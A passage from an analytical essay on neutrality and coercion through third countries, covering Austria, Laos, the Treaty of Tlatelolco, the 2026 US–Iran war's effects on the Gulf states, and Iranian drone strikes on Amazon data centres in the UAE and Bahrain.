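Neutrality also gave Moscow a way to put pressure on Austria, because Soviet officials could object to almost anything they disliked as a breach of Austria's promise to be neutral. In 1956 Austria dropped its plan to join the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, largely because of Soviet objections. In 1968, after Moscow complained about coverage of the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Austrian chancellor tried to persuade broadcasters to soften it. Moscow afterwards raised its annual oil deliveries from 500,000 to 750,000 tons, which Mueller regards as a reward for Austria's passivity.

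The State Treaty also banned Austria from having missiles, including anti-aircraft missiles. Austria repeatedly asked for permission to buy some. In 1979 the Soviet defence minister replied, "You don't need them." By then, Moscow's allies and neutral Finland had escaped similar bans in their peace treaties.

These burdens were modest compared with occupation, let alone with what happened in Laos. But a guarantor that can define what neutrality requires has some control over the neutral country's choices. A country caught between the United States and China could face the same problem if either claimed the right to decide which contracts or partnerships neutrality allowed.

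### Was it only geography?

A sceptic of treaties could say that Austria simply had a better location. Laos lay across a wartime supply route, while Austria was in a quiet part of a continent where the front line had stopped moving. Mueller himself lists Austria's peripheral position, its small size, the rough balance between the blocs and the low level of conflict nearby among the conditions that made the settlement possible.

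The objection is largely right, but geography alone cannot explain the outcome. Austria was protected because nobody was fighting a war for which they needed it. Its location was militarily useful, since NATO's shortest route to Italy crossed it from north to south and the Danube offered the Warsaw Pact a way into West Germany from the east. Belgium was also neutral and in the way, and Germany invaded it in both 1914 and 1940.

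A country cannot make itself neutral if a neighbouring great power refuses to accept it, as Austria's neighbour Hungary found in 1956. On 1 November its government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact and becoming neutral like Austria, and three days later Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising. The two countries had similar geography, but Moscow had agreed to Austria's neutrality and saw Hungary's as a dire threat.

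The two countries' governments also differed. Austria had one government, whose two main parties agreed on the essentials of neutrality, and it could disarm fighters who crossed its border. Laos had three armies, and outsiders armed all of them. Souvanna could promise that nobody would cross his country from north to south, but he couldn't enforce that promise.

Law probably made some difference. Without the neutrality law, Austria would have had weaker grounds for objecting to the American flights in 1958, and Washington might not have promised to stop them. But this effect was small compared with the departure of four armies, which left because all four governments had decided to withdraw them.

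### Tlatelolco: a region without nuclear weapons

Brazil raised the idea of a nuclear-free Latin America at the United Nations in 1962, and the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba that October made it urgent. Cuba's government had agreed to host the missiles, but the rest of the region had no say and could have suffered badly in a nuclear war. Mexico led the negotiations that followed. Governments shared an interest in not hosting launch sites, whether or not they were close to Washington, because the sites would make their countries targets.

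Latin American countries signed the treaty on 14 February 1967 in the Mexico City district of Tlatelolco. It created the first *nuclear-weapon-free zone* in an inhabited region. Members may not test, make, acquire or store nuclear weapons, or let anyone else keep them on their territory. In 2002, Cuba became the last of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean to join.

Members must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They also report twice a year to a regional body, OPANAL, that they have done nothing the treaty forbids. Originally, a member that suspected another of cheating could ask OPANAL for a special inspection, and a member under suspicion could request one to clear its name. In 1992 the members agreed to leave special inspections to the IAEA. The system was far stronger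 than the one in Laos because it had a permanent staff, a technical task and, for the most part, governments willing to let inspectors in.

The Latin American treaty has gaps. The inspectors account for nuclear material at declared sites in member countries, but they do not board American or Russian submarines. The original treaty also had a clause on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, which some governments read as permission to develop explosive devices. The Netherlands attached a declaration on this point, recorded in the Dutch government's Treaty Database under *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, that the same rules must apply to Suriname and the Netherlands Antilles.

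Two protocols deal with outside powers. Under the first, countries responsible for territories in the region agree to keep nuclear weapons out of them. The Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that Britain ratified it in 1969 and the Netherlands in 1971, but the United States did not until 1981 and France not until 1992.

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have all ratified the second protocol, in which they promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. Diplomats call this a *negative security assurance* because it is a promise to refrain from attacking, rather than to come to a member's aid.

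### What the nuclear powers held back

Four of the five, all except China, attached declarations explaining how they understood their obligations. The United States declared that if a member attacked another country with the help of a nuclear power, it would regard the attack as incompatible with that member's obligations, so the American promise might no longer apply. The Soviet Union made a similar exception for members that commit aggression. The United States also maintained that members could let nuclear-armed ships pass through their waters, while the Soviet Union argued that this would go against the treaty's purpose.

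These exceptions would apply when a country most needed the assurance. A Latin American government in a war involving one nuclear power would be most at risk from another, and each power would decide for itself whether that government had forfeited its protection.

The region's governments have long asked for the declarations to be changed. OPANAL (2017) called on the nuclear powers to revise or eliminate them. A conference in Mexico City repeated the request in 2022, according to NTI, a nuclear-risk research organisation. OPANAL (2026) asked again in February, calling the declarations contrary to "the letter and spirit of the Treaty". The region has no way to make the powers improve on the promise they gave through ratification.

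### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

A sceptic could argue that the Treaty of Tlatelolco recorded what the powers already wanted. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962 because of a direct confrontation with the United States, more than four years before the treaty existed. By the time the United States accepted the first protocol in 1981, both superpowers had submarines and long-range missiles that could reach each other without a base in the Caribbean, so they lost little by giving up sites there.

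Southeast Asia's experience supports this view. Its governments signed a similar treaty in 1995, covering their land and wide areas of sea that nuclear-armed submarines might cross. By early 2025 none of the five nuclear powers had signed its protocol. They were more willing to make promises about a region where they had little use for nuclear weapons than about waters where the United States and China compete.

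The treaty was also slow to restrain its most capable members. Argentina and Brazil both ran nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s with facilities closed to international inspectors. Argentina had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Brazil had ratified it on the condition that every eligible country and outside power join first, so the treaty was not yet in force there. The two countries opened their facilities to each other in the early 1990s, after military rule had ended in both, and fully joined the treaty in 1994. The treaty gave them a ready-made commitment to join once their politics had changed.

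The best evidence of restraint comes from the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain fought Argentina over islands inside the zone. In 2003 the British defence ministry admitted that some of its ships had carried nuclear depth charges, which are used against submarines, because there had been no time to unload them all before sailing. It said it had kept these ships out of the islands' territorial waters to avoid breaching the treaty. The admission came two decades after the war, and Britain says it never intended to use the weapons, but the treaty apparently changed where a nuclear power sent its ships in wartime.

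A treaty that records an existing preference can become useful if that preference changes. A government that wanted to put nuclear weapons in Latin America today would need a host country willing to break a treaty with 32 neighbours, and inspectors might notice the preparations. These obstacles would not stop a determined superpower, but they did not exist in 1962. The treaty text reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law also lets some members suspend their obligations if a new nuclear power emerges, until that power ratifies the second protocol.

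Southeast Asia, the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia have copied the idea with zones of their own, and Mongolia has a similar status by itself. According to OPANAL, a 1975 United Nations study helped establish the term "nuclear-weapon-free zone". OPANAL's members proposed the new study that the UN has since commissioned.

### Conditions for keeping rivals out

The clearest condition is that every armed party that could break the agreement, including regional ones, must be able to stay out without giving up much. The two superpowers could do so in Austria and Laos, and they left both countries. The agreement on Laos failed because North Vietnam needed to stay and neither superpower made it leave. Anyone designing such an agreement for a country between the United States and China would also have to ask which of the two rivals' partners needed something there.

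These treaties also work better when breaches are easy to see and someone is free to report them. Austria did better without inspectors than Laos did with them, because Austrians could see the planes and newspapers could print the story. In Latin America, inspectors had something specific to measure, and governments mostly cooperated. But detecting a breach is useful only if someone will act on it. American officials knew that thousands of North Vietnamese troops had stayed in Laos, and they responded by breaking the agreement too.

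The country needs a government that wants the arrangement and controls its territory. Austria had one, and so did most of Latin America. Laos, the only failure among the three, did not, and it was also on a wartime supply route that outsiders could not inspect. Because Laos lacked every condition at once, nobody can tell from these cases which one mattered most.

None of these agreements had to survive a war between the great powers. Warsaw Pact planners did not expect Austria's neutrality to last through one, and the nuclear powers' declarations leave it unclear how much of their promise to Latin America would hold. A better test would be a country that both rivals could leave alone without much loss but that had a weak government, or one that had a strong government and territory a rival badly needed. Neither Austria nor Laos fit either description, and the powers had to give up only one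 kind of weapon under Tlatelolco.

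## The Gulf states in the Iran war of 2026

The Gulf monarchies had no treaty like Austria's to keep them out of a war between stronger powers, so several relied on promises to Iran instead. Saudi Arabia said it would not let anyone use its territory or airspace for an attack, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kuwait gave similar assurances, as Kudrin recounts in *The U.S.-Iran War* (2026). But most of these countries hosted American forces. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired on its Gulf neighbours within hours.

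Iran could not defeat the United States, so it hurt the Gulf states, which host American bases and export oil that the world needs. The war is the fullest recent test of triangular coercion, with Iran as the coercer, the United States as the target and the Gulf states as intermediaries. It is much weaker evidence of how two AI-armed rivals would fight, because Iran has nothing comparable to American chips, AI companies or military software, and it attacked its neighbours mainly with missiles and drones.

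### From the first strikes to the June memorandum

In the weeks before the war, Oman carried messages between Washington and Tehran, and Gulf governments were cautiously hopeful, according to *The Future of the Gulf's Security Order* (Alhenaki, 2026). The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its senior commanders. Iran responded by striking all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Oman), despite Oman's role as mediator. It had never struck all six at once before.

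From 4 March Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel between Iran and Oman that carried about a fifth of the world's oil. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours and said Iran would not attack them unless the United States attacked from their territory. Iran's strikes on them continued, which suggests he did not control the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that carried out many of them. On 18 March Israel bombed Iran's largest gas field, and Iran retaliated by striking Qatar's main liquefied natural gas plant.

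Later that month President Trump threatened to strike Iran's power stations if it did not reopen the strait within 48 hours. Iran responded by threatening energy plants across the region and the desalination plants that supply civilians there with drinking water. Trump postponed the strikes, but on 30 March he widened his threat to include oil wells and possibly Iran's desalination plants.

Pakistan brokered a ceasefire that began on 8 April. Peace talks in Islamabad failed within days, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports while Iran kept the strait closed. On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that lifted both the blockade and the closure and allowed 60 days to negotiate a lasting settlement.

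US and Iranian negotiators made little progress at talks in Doha that ended on 1 July. They went back over matters they had supposedly settled two weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran wanted other countries to recognise its control of the Strait of Hormuz, and it planned to charge ships a toll from mid-August.

### From the July fighting to December

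On 7 July Iran fired on three commercial ships near the strait. An American official called this a "gross violation" of the memorandum (Brown and Harvey, *Iran strikes three vessels near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Trump declared the ceasefire "OVER!" (The Week, *Trump issues fresh warning as US demands Iran secure Strait of Hormuz*, 2026), and the United States resumed its attacks and later its blockade.

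Oman and Qatar tried to mediate, but Iran still insisted that ships use a route under its control (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026, *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open*). In early August, Iran and Oman seemed close to an arrangement. For 60 days, Iran would manage inbound ships along its own coast, and Oman would manage outbound ships along the opposite coast in "coordination" with Iran. Fighting would stop and the American blockade would end. Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) reported that Washington seemed ready to accept this in the hope that Iran would later give way on its nuclear programme.

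The memorandum's 60 days ran out in mid-August, and by 28 August Trump had rejected a return to the strait deal in favour of economic pressure, according to Hilotin's *Trump shuts the door on Iran deal*. In September, negotiators in New York discussed reopening the strait and lifting the blockade in phases, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). In early November, the US spoke of progress and Iran offered new conditions, according to Gulf News' *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*. The two sides had still not reached an agreement by early December.

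Both closures were in force in early December. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), a repost of CBS reporting, said that the American blockade had redirected 163 commercial ships. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the region, said it had stopped Iran from exporting more than $35 billion worth of oil (Goldberg, *US forces disable tanker in Gulf of Oman after repeated blockade violations*, 2026). American forces had also been destroying unmanned boats that they said Iran was using to lay mines.

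On 5 December the IRGC's navy announced that explosions and fires had struck five oil tankers, which it accused of smuggling crude and using unauthorised routes. It had made a similar announcement about four tankers on 30 October, gCaptain reported in *Iran's IRGC Navy Says Four Tankers Catch Fire In Strait Of Hormuz* (2026). On 6 December an American aircraft disabled the *Fogas*, a gas tanker registered in Angola. CENTCOM said the ship had come from an Iranian port and that it knew of no injuries among the crew. A tracking service listed the ship's last stop as Duqm in Oman, DeCamp reported for the campaigning site Antiwar.com in *US Bombs Tanker It Claims Was Attempting To ‘Violate the Blockade’* (2026). A civilian crew could thus come under fire from either Iran or the United States, depending on its route.

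### Why Iran widened the war

The political scientist Robert Pape explained Iran's strategy in *Foreign Affairs* that March as *horizontal escalation*, widening a conflict to more countries or sectors instead of intensifying it in one place. This lets a weaker state that cannot win on the battlefield give more governments, industries and voters a reason to want the war to end. According to *Why escalation favours Iran* (Pape, 2026), the weaker side first shows that it has survived the opening blow, then strikes many countries, which turns a military contest into a political one. After that it only has to hold out, because the political strain on its enemies grows with time.

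He counted at least nine countries that Iran had struck or aimed at, most of them hosts to American forces. *Visualizing Iran's Escalation Strategy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counted fourteen in the first six days. Iran also escalated vertically, choosing more damaging kinds of target. Within a day it had moved from military bases to apartment buildings and hotels, and within three days it had hit airports, ports, energy facilities and data centres. By late March the UAE had intercepted at least 2,100 missiles and drones. Iran had targeted it more often than any other country, including Israel.

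Pape thought Iran wanted to ruin the reputation for safety that brings investors and tourists to Dubai and Doha, make hosting American forces more harmful to the host countries, turn Gulf publics against their rulers, and push up the price of oil.

His historical precedents fit the Gulf only loosely. In January 1968 communist forces attacked more than a hundred cities and towns in South Vietnam and damaged American confidence in the war. In 1999 Serbia answered NATO's bombing by driving more than a million Albanians out of their homes in Kosovo, which put European governments under strain, but Serbia gave in after 78 days. Both cases show that a weaker side can respond to bombing by hurting people somewhere else. But South Vietnam was already at war and Kosovo was a Serbian province, so neither case is much evidence of what happens when the weaker side attacks countries that are trying to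 stay out.

Iran used its neighbours as both leverage and hostages. According to The Soufan Center, it attacked Kuwait to make the country's leaders expel American artillery troops who had been striking southern Iran. That pressure depended on the Kuwaiti government acting, whereas threats against desalination plants made hostages of everyone who drank the water, whatever their governments did. Kuwait and Qatar get nearly all their drinking water from the sea.

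The six governments responded differently. Most of the details below come from Alhenaki and The Soufan Center.

| Country | Some of what Iran hit | What its government did |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Industrial zones and luxury districts in Abu Dhabi | Bombed Iran, reportedly for several months |
| Saudi Arabia | Riyadh and the eastern oilfields | Joined an American strike on Iraqi militias in July |
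| Kuwait | Its airport and power grid | Joined a bombing raid on Iran in July |
| Bahrain | Its refinery | Joined the same raid |
| Qatar | An early-warning radar, an American air base and gas facilities | Mediated; no known attack on Iran |
| Oman | Targets on the first day | Mediated; no known attack on Iran |

### How the pressure reached Trump

At the end of July Trump was threatening a large new round of strikes. Iran said it would retaliate across the region if he went ahead, and named desalination plants among the targets. Gulf leaders then persuaded Trump to hold off and give Oman's talks with Iran more time, according to The Soufan Center. Brennan reported in *20 ships crossed Strait of Hormuz over weekend, Kpler says* (2026) that over the weekend of 1 and 2 August Trump pulled back from major strikes, as he had done before.

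This case follows each step of Sobelman's three-actor model. Iran threatened people in the Gulf, their rulers appealed to Washington, and Washington changed its plans. Washington had reason to listen to them because American forces were fighting from bases in their countries.

The Gulf leaders' influence is harder to judge, because nobody has published a record of what they told Trump and he had his own reasons to wait. The Oman talks looked promising, in March he had already backed away from striking power stations, and congressional elections were three months off, with fuel prices high. The Gulf leaders may have swayed a decision that was already close, much as Soviet pressure probably did in Washington in 1973.

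In late March the rulers of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain had reportedly urged Trump to continue the war until Iran's leadership changed. Alhenaki reports that Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, said his country supported finishing the American campaign. This is a problem for anyone who tries to coerce a rival through a third party, because the people under attack may want the rival to give way, but may equally want it to destroy their attacker. At the end of July the rulers did ask for restraint, as Iran wanted, perhaps because months of damage had changed their minds, or because losing the water supply would have been much worse than anything Iran had yet done.

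Iran's gains were also limited. The pressure helped to stop an escalation, and in early December Trump was still boasting that the United States was winning "without even using major force". But Iran also wanted the blockade lifted, its control of the strait recognised and American troops out of the Gulf, and by then it had secured none of these from Washington. This fits the general pattern that deterrence is easier than compellence. Trump could more easily put off an attack than give up a blockade he thought was working.

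Iran was also pressing American voters. In *IRAN'S STRATEGY FOR THE U.S. MIDTERMS* (August 2026), Pape argued that Iran had survived the military campaign and would now try to defeat Trump's presidency politically. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, and many commentators partly blamed the war and its economic effects. The blockade was still in place a month later.

### The Gulf states fight back

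Some of Iran's neighbours retaliated, though Iran had assumed they would not dare. The UAE secretly bombed an Iranian refinery on Lavan Island in April, just after Trump had announced the ceasefire. In July Bahrain and Kuwait joined the UAE in a raid on Iranian military targets, the first known attack by either country on Iranian soil.

Saudi Arabia was more cautious. Iranian-backed militias in Iraq had been sending drones against its oil facilities, and on 29 July the kingdom joined the United States in bombing the militias' bases near Basra. The strike killed more than 25 militia members and several IRGC advisers. The Soufan Center notes that the Saudis avoided hitting Iran itself by striking in Iraq, and a Saudi spokesman said the kingdom was not seeking escalation. Days later, Gulf leaders talked Trump out of a bigger attack. Some of them were evidently willing to hit back at Iran and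 its allies but did not want the United States to escalate in a way that would cut off their water.

These strikes did not stop the attacks. Iran and its Iraqi allies continued to hit Kuwait in the first week of August, and on 4 August the IRGC sent three drones against an American base there. A threat to retaliate deters only if it adds noticeably to what the attacker already expects to suffer. Iran was already under attack from the United States and Israel, so a few raids by Bahrain and Kuwait probably did not add much. A great power still at peace with its rival would have more to lose, and the same retaliation might worry it more.

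Fighting back also spread the war to other people. Iran encouraged the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen, to blockade Saudi shipping in the Red Sea from 22 July, and by 5 August they had targeted eight ships. The fighting grew through the autumn. On 3 December a Houthi strike on a Saudi naval base killed four senior Syrian officers, Ya Libnan reported, and a Houthi-run news outlet said a Saudi attack outside Sanaa, Yemen's capital, had killed eight children. Saudi-backed forces claimed to have killed 327 Houthi fighters in a few hours. Both sides' figures are wartime claims, but Yemenis were clearly suffering from a dispute that had begun between Washington and Tehran.

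Iran's strategy may reduce its leverage in the longer run. Alhenaki expects the Gulf states to try to weaken and isolate Iran while arming themselves. In the first three days of the war, the Gulf states fired more American-made Patriot interceptor missiles than Ukraine had in four years. They have since looked for suppliers in Europe and signed security agreements with Ukraine. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which are often at odds, have started to link their coastal cities by a route that bypasses Hormuz.

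Saudi Arabia already had one such route, the 750-mile East-West Pipeline, which was built during the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s and carries oil to Yanbu on the Red Sea. The state oil company raised the flow to the pipeline's maximum of 7 million barrels a day, barely a third of what used to go through the strait. The UAE can also send some of its oil around Hormuz, but Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar have no meaningful way to do so. Bypass routes can also be attacked, and the ships the Houthis attacked included a Saudi tanker off Yanbu.

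### Residents, migrant workers and crews

By early May, Iran had sent more than 4,300 missiles and drones against the Gulf states. Air defences stopped many of them, but even a successful interception could hurt people below. In Bahrain, a drone strike and the attempt to intercept it injured people in a residential area. In Kuwait, American troops had moved from their usual base to Bubiyan Island, which put a new area at risk, and debris injured civilians after Iran attacked the troops there.

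Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE and Qatar, and many are labourers, drivers, cleaners and domestic workers from South and Southeast Asia and Africa. Pape mentions reports that Iranian attacks had killed foreign workers in the UAE in the first two weeks of the war. These workers were bystanders in both senses of the term. Their own governments were not parties to the war, and they could not vote in the countries where they lived, so they had no say in decisions about American bases or raids on Iran. Leaving was hard because the attacks closed airports and because labourers who went home might lose the wages that supported their families.

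The plan to damage Dubai's image depended more on wealthier foreigners than on migrant workers. The government notices at once if bankers and tourists leave, while an employer can often replace a frightened labourer. Migrant workers could therefore suffer greatly without adding much to the pressure on the rulers or on Washington. Governments that evacuate their own citizens or build shelters for them do not necessarily help these workers.

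Crews at sea were in a similar position. By early December, at least 24 seafarers and a port worker had died in the Hormuz crisis, and more than 35 people had been injured. A ship's owner, flag, crew and cargo may come from four different countries, making it unclear which government is supposed to protect the people on board.

### Fuel and food far from the Gulf

The closure affected far more people than the missiles did. Alhenaki gives the main figures:

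- Gulf producers cut their output by at least 10 million barrels of oil a day.
- The closure took away supplies equal to about 20 percent of the world's consumption of petroleum liquids.
- Qatar's state energy company suspended its LNG contracts, which removed 20 percent of the LNG that countries trade.
- Forecasters expected Brent crude, the international benchmark, to average about $96 a barrel in 2026.

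The International Energy Agency called it the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Traffic through the strait recovered very slowly. Only 20 ships passed through over the first weekend of August, according to Kpler, a shipping-data company that Brennan cites. Before the war, around 100 ships passed through each day.

A shortage like this hurts poor importers most, because rich countries can draw on reserves and outbid them for the remaining cargoes. A country that imports 100,000 barrels a day must pay an extra $365 million a year, usually in dollars, for every $10 rise in the price of a barrel. Drivers in Vietnam were queuing for petrol and panic-buying within two weeks of the first strikes. Pakistan, which brokered the April ceasefire, normally buys most of its LNG from Qatar, and without gas its power stations produce less electricity.

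Higher gas prices also raise food prices, though more slowly. Manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, and the Gulf is one of the main exporters. A farmer who cannot afford fertiliser at planting time has a smaller harvest months later, so some of the hunger from a closure can come after ships are moving again.

If the test is whether a plan needs its victims, most poor importers were a side effect of harm that Iran intended for others. Iran wanted the damage to the world economy because it hoped high prices would deter Trump and any later president from another war. The prices that mattered for this were those paid by American voters and in large economies whose leaders Washington listens to. The plan would have worked about as well if Pakistan and Vietnam had been immune and everyone had known it.

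Iran could therefore have spared them without weakening the strategy much, by letting cargoes of fertiliser and cooking gas for poor countries through while still holding up oil for rich ones. In practice such exceptions are difficult, because oil and gas sell on a world market and a shortage in one place raises prices in others. The US Navy would also have had to cooperate in exempting any cargo from an Iranian port.

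### Does hosting a base forfeit neutrality?

The law of neutrality comes mainly from two treaties of 1907, Hague Convention V on land war and Hague Convention XIII on war at sea. Warring states may not violate neutral territory or move troops and war supplies across it. In return, a neutral state may not supply warships, ammunition or other war material, and it must stop either side from using its territory for military operations. Sri Lanka followed this tradition in March when it interned an Iranian naval ship, keeping it out of the war.

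Kudrin points out that the Gulf states most involved are not parties to these conventions, although many scholars think the rules bind every country as customary law. She also explains how badly the rules fit permanent foreign bases.

The argument that the Gulf states forfeited their neutrality starts from a neutral state's duty to prevent warring states from using its territory. Al Udeid in Qatar houses the centre that directs American air operations across the region, and bases in Bahrain and Kuwait provide command and supplies. On this view, it makes no difference that the governments agreed to these bases in peacetime, because Article 3 of Hague V also forbids a warring state to use certain installations that it set up on neutral soil before the war. Article 3 covers wireless stations and similar equipment for communicating with forces, so it applies more readily to an air command centre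 than to a runway. If American troops fired missiles at Iran from Kuwaiti soil, Kuwait's assurance that nobody would do so counted for very little.

The Gulf governments argue that they forbade any attack from their territory and did not take part. Shooting down a missile over Doha is self-defence, even if it also protects American refuelling planes on the ground, and Hague V expressly allows a neutral to resist violations by force. A government with a small army has no practical way to stop a superpower from using a base once a war begins. The UN Charter also strengthens their position, because it bans force against another state except in narrow cases such as self-defence. The British military manual states that the Charter has largely superseded the older law of neutrality. The Security Council passed a resolution condemning Iran's strikes on the Gulf states.

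Kudrin concludes that the law leaves both sides very little room. Iran must either strike a base, and so use force on the territory of a state that has not entered the war, or accept attacks from there. Some military manuals allow a warring state to use force to end a serious violation if the neutral state cannot or will not end it and no other timely option exists. The force must be no more than is needed.

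Even on the reading most favourable to Iran, this covers only the bases. It could justify striking a runway at Al Udeid that American bombers were using, but not hitting a hotel in Dubai or threatening a city's water, because neither would stop anything the American forces were doing. If a country loses its neutrality, its military targets become open to attack, but its civilians keep the protection that civilians have in any war. The dispute over bases therefore matters less to residents than it first appears, because much of what Iran did to them would have been unlawful either way.

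Four of the governments later began to attack Iran or its allies. Self-defence may make their raids lawful, but a state that bombs targets in another country is no longer plausibly neutral. Some may also share responsibility for American conduct. Under the general rules on state responsibility, a government that knowingly makes a real contribution to another state's unlawful act is also responsible for it, but a government that merely should have known is not.

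American forces also operate from permanent bases in Japan and South Korea, where they share radar and missile-defence data with the host countries' forces. In a war between the United States and China, those governments might want to say they were not involved, as the UAE and Kuwait did, and China would have the same reasons as Iran to doubt it. A non-aligned country considering hosting a foreign base could demand the right to shut it down when a war starts, but it would also need a way to enforce that right against the troops already inside.

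## Data centres in third countries as targets

A data centre is harder to identify as a military site than an airbase, because it can run a bank's app and an army's software in the same building, and outsiders cannot see which it is running. Early on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. A drone soon came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that this was believed to be the first time anyone had deliberately attacked data centres from the air in a conflict.

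### What failed, and what AWS could not recover

AWS groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into *availability zones*, separate sites that can take over if another has a fire or a power cut. The UAE region had three zones, and the drones knocked out two at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans failed because they depend on the other zones surviving. Bahrain lost one zone at first. AWS's own notices, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), describe structural damage, lost power and further damage from the water used to fight fires. According to The Stack, a technology news site, AWS initially blamed unnamed "objects" and took nearly 36 hours to mention drones.

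Rented servers, file storage, databases and the services that ran on them became unreliable. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that customers of four large UAE banks had trouble with apps or phone banking. One of them, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, lost its app and call centre and sent people with urgent business to its branches. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* points out that branches were little use to thousands of labourers who depend on their phones to collect wages and send money home. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, and two payment companies also went down.

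In early March AWS expected repairs to take at least a day. By 30 April it had suspended billing and was warning that repairs would take several more months, according to *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (Tech Newsday, 2026). A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took that whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS announced it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March.

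AWS said most customers had restored backups elsewhere or copied out data they could still reach, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Customers who had no backups and could not reach their data lost it for good. AWS promised updates on the UAE within months and on Bahrain in early 2027.

### What Iran said it was doing

Iran gave several reasons for attacking Amazon, and some of its claims have no outside support. The Iranian claims below come mainly from Kahn, Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* and Kamiar's *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

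| Date | What AWS or a Gulf government confirmed | What Iran claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Direct hits on two UAE sites, and damage in Bahrain from a drone nearby | It struck the Bahrain site on purpose, to identify its role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work |
| Early April | A fire at a company's facility in Bahrain after an Iranian attack | It destroyed an Amazon centre in retaliation for assassinations |
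| 21 July | Nothing | Several cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain, in answer to an American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant |

UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain* reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed the April fire but not that the site was destroyed. In China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026), the IRGC called the April strike its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms in the region. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had deliberately hit the Bahrain site in March. The March damage may have been a near miss, or an accident that Iranian media later presented as planned.

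The July claim is the weakest. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for it. The region had already been offline for months, so the continuing outage could not show whether the claim was true.

In March Iran said it was interested in what the data centres did for the American military, but by April the IRGC was presenting its attacks as punishment. It warned that strikes on American companies would continue if the aggression against Iran did. It also threatened Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others, and told their staff to leave their workplaces. Such threats put pressure on companies and host governments as well as on Washington, so they are closer to triangular coercion than to an attempt to disable military computing.

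### Gulf AI projects after the strikes

Iran also threatened a much larger project, Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster of AI computers under construction in Abu Dhabi for a group of mostly American companies. In April its armed forces released a video that purported to show the cluster's location. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed a site near Al Dhafra, an airbase that hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

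Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned campus that would draw 5 gigawatts. Officials had intended to build the campus on a single site of ten square miles, but Reuters reports that they will now probably spread most of it around the country. They are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including the military's. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going to plan.

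The war has made these projects riskier without stopping them. In September, the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had planned to take a fifth of the campus's capacity, still had not signed a lease. The same month, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reported that Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, was going ahead with plans for more than 6 gigawatts. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that OpenAI had signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that builders had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts by December.

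Iran had not frightened AI companies out of the Gulf by the end of the year, if that was its aim. But the long outage gives companies a reason to keep copies of their data elsewhere, and insurers a reason to charge more.

### Was the American military using these computers?

Several news organisations reported that the American military used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, during its strikes on Iran. Kahn lists the reported uses as making intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. Claude runs on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Amazon is one of four companies contracted to supply the Pentagon's main cloud-computing programme. If a model helps to choose what to bomb, the computers running it are part of the fighting, and an enemy has a military reason to disable them.

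None of this shows that the buildings Iran hit were doing such work. AWS has data centres in many countries, and the Pentagon has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the version of Claude that the military ran on AWS was unclassified.

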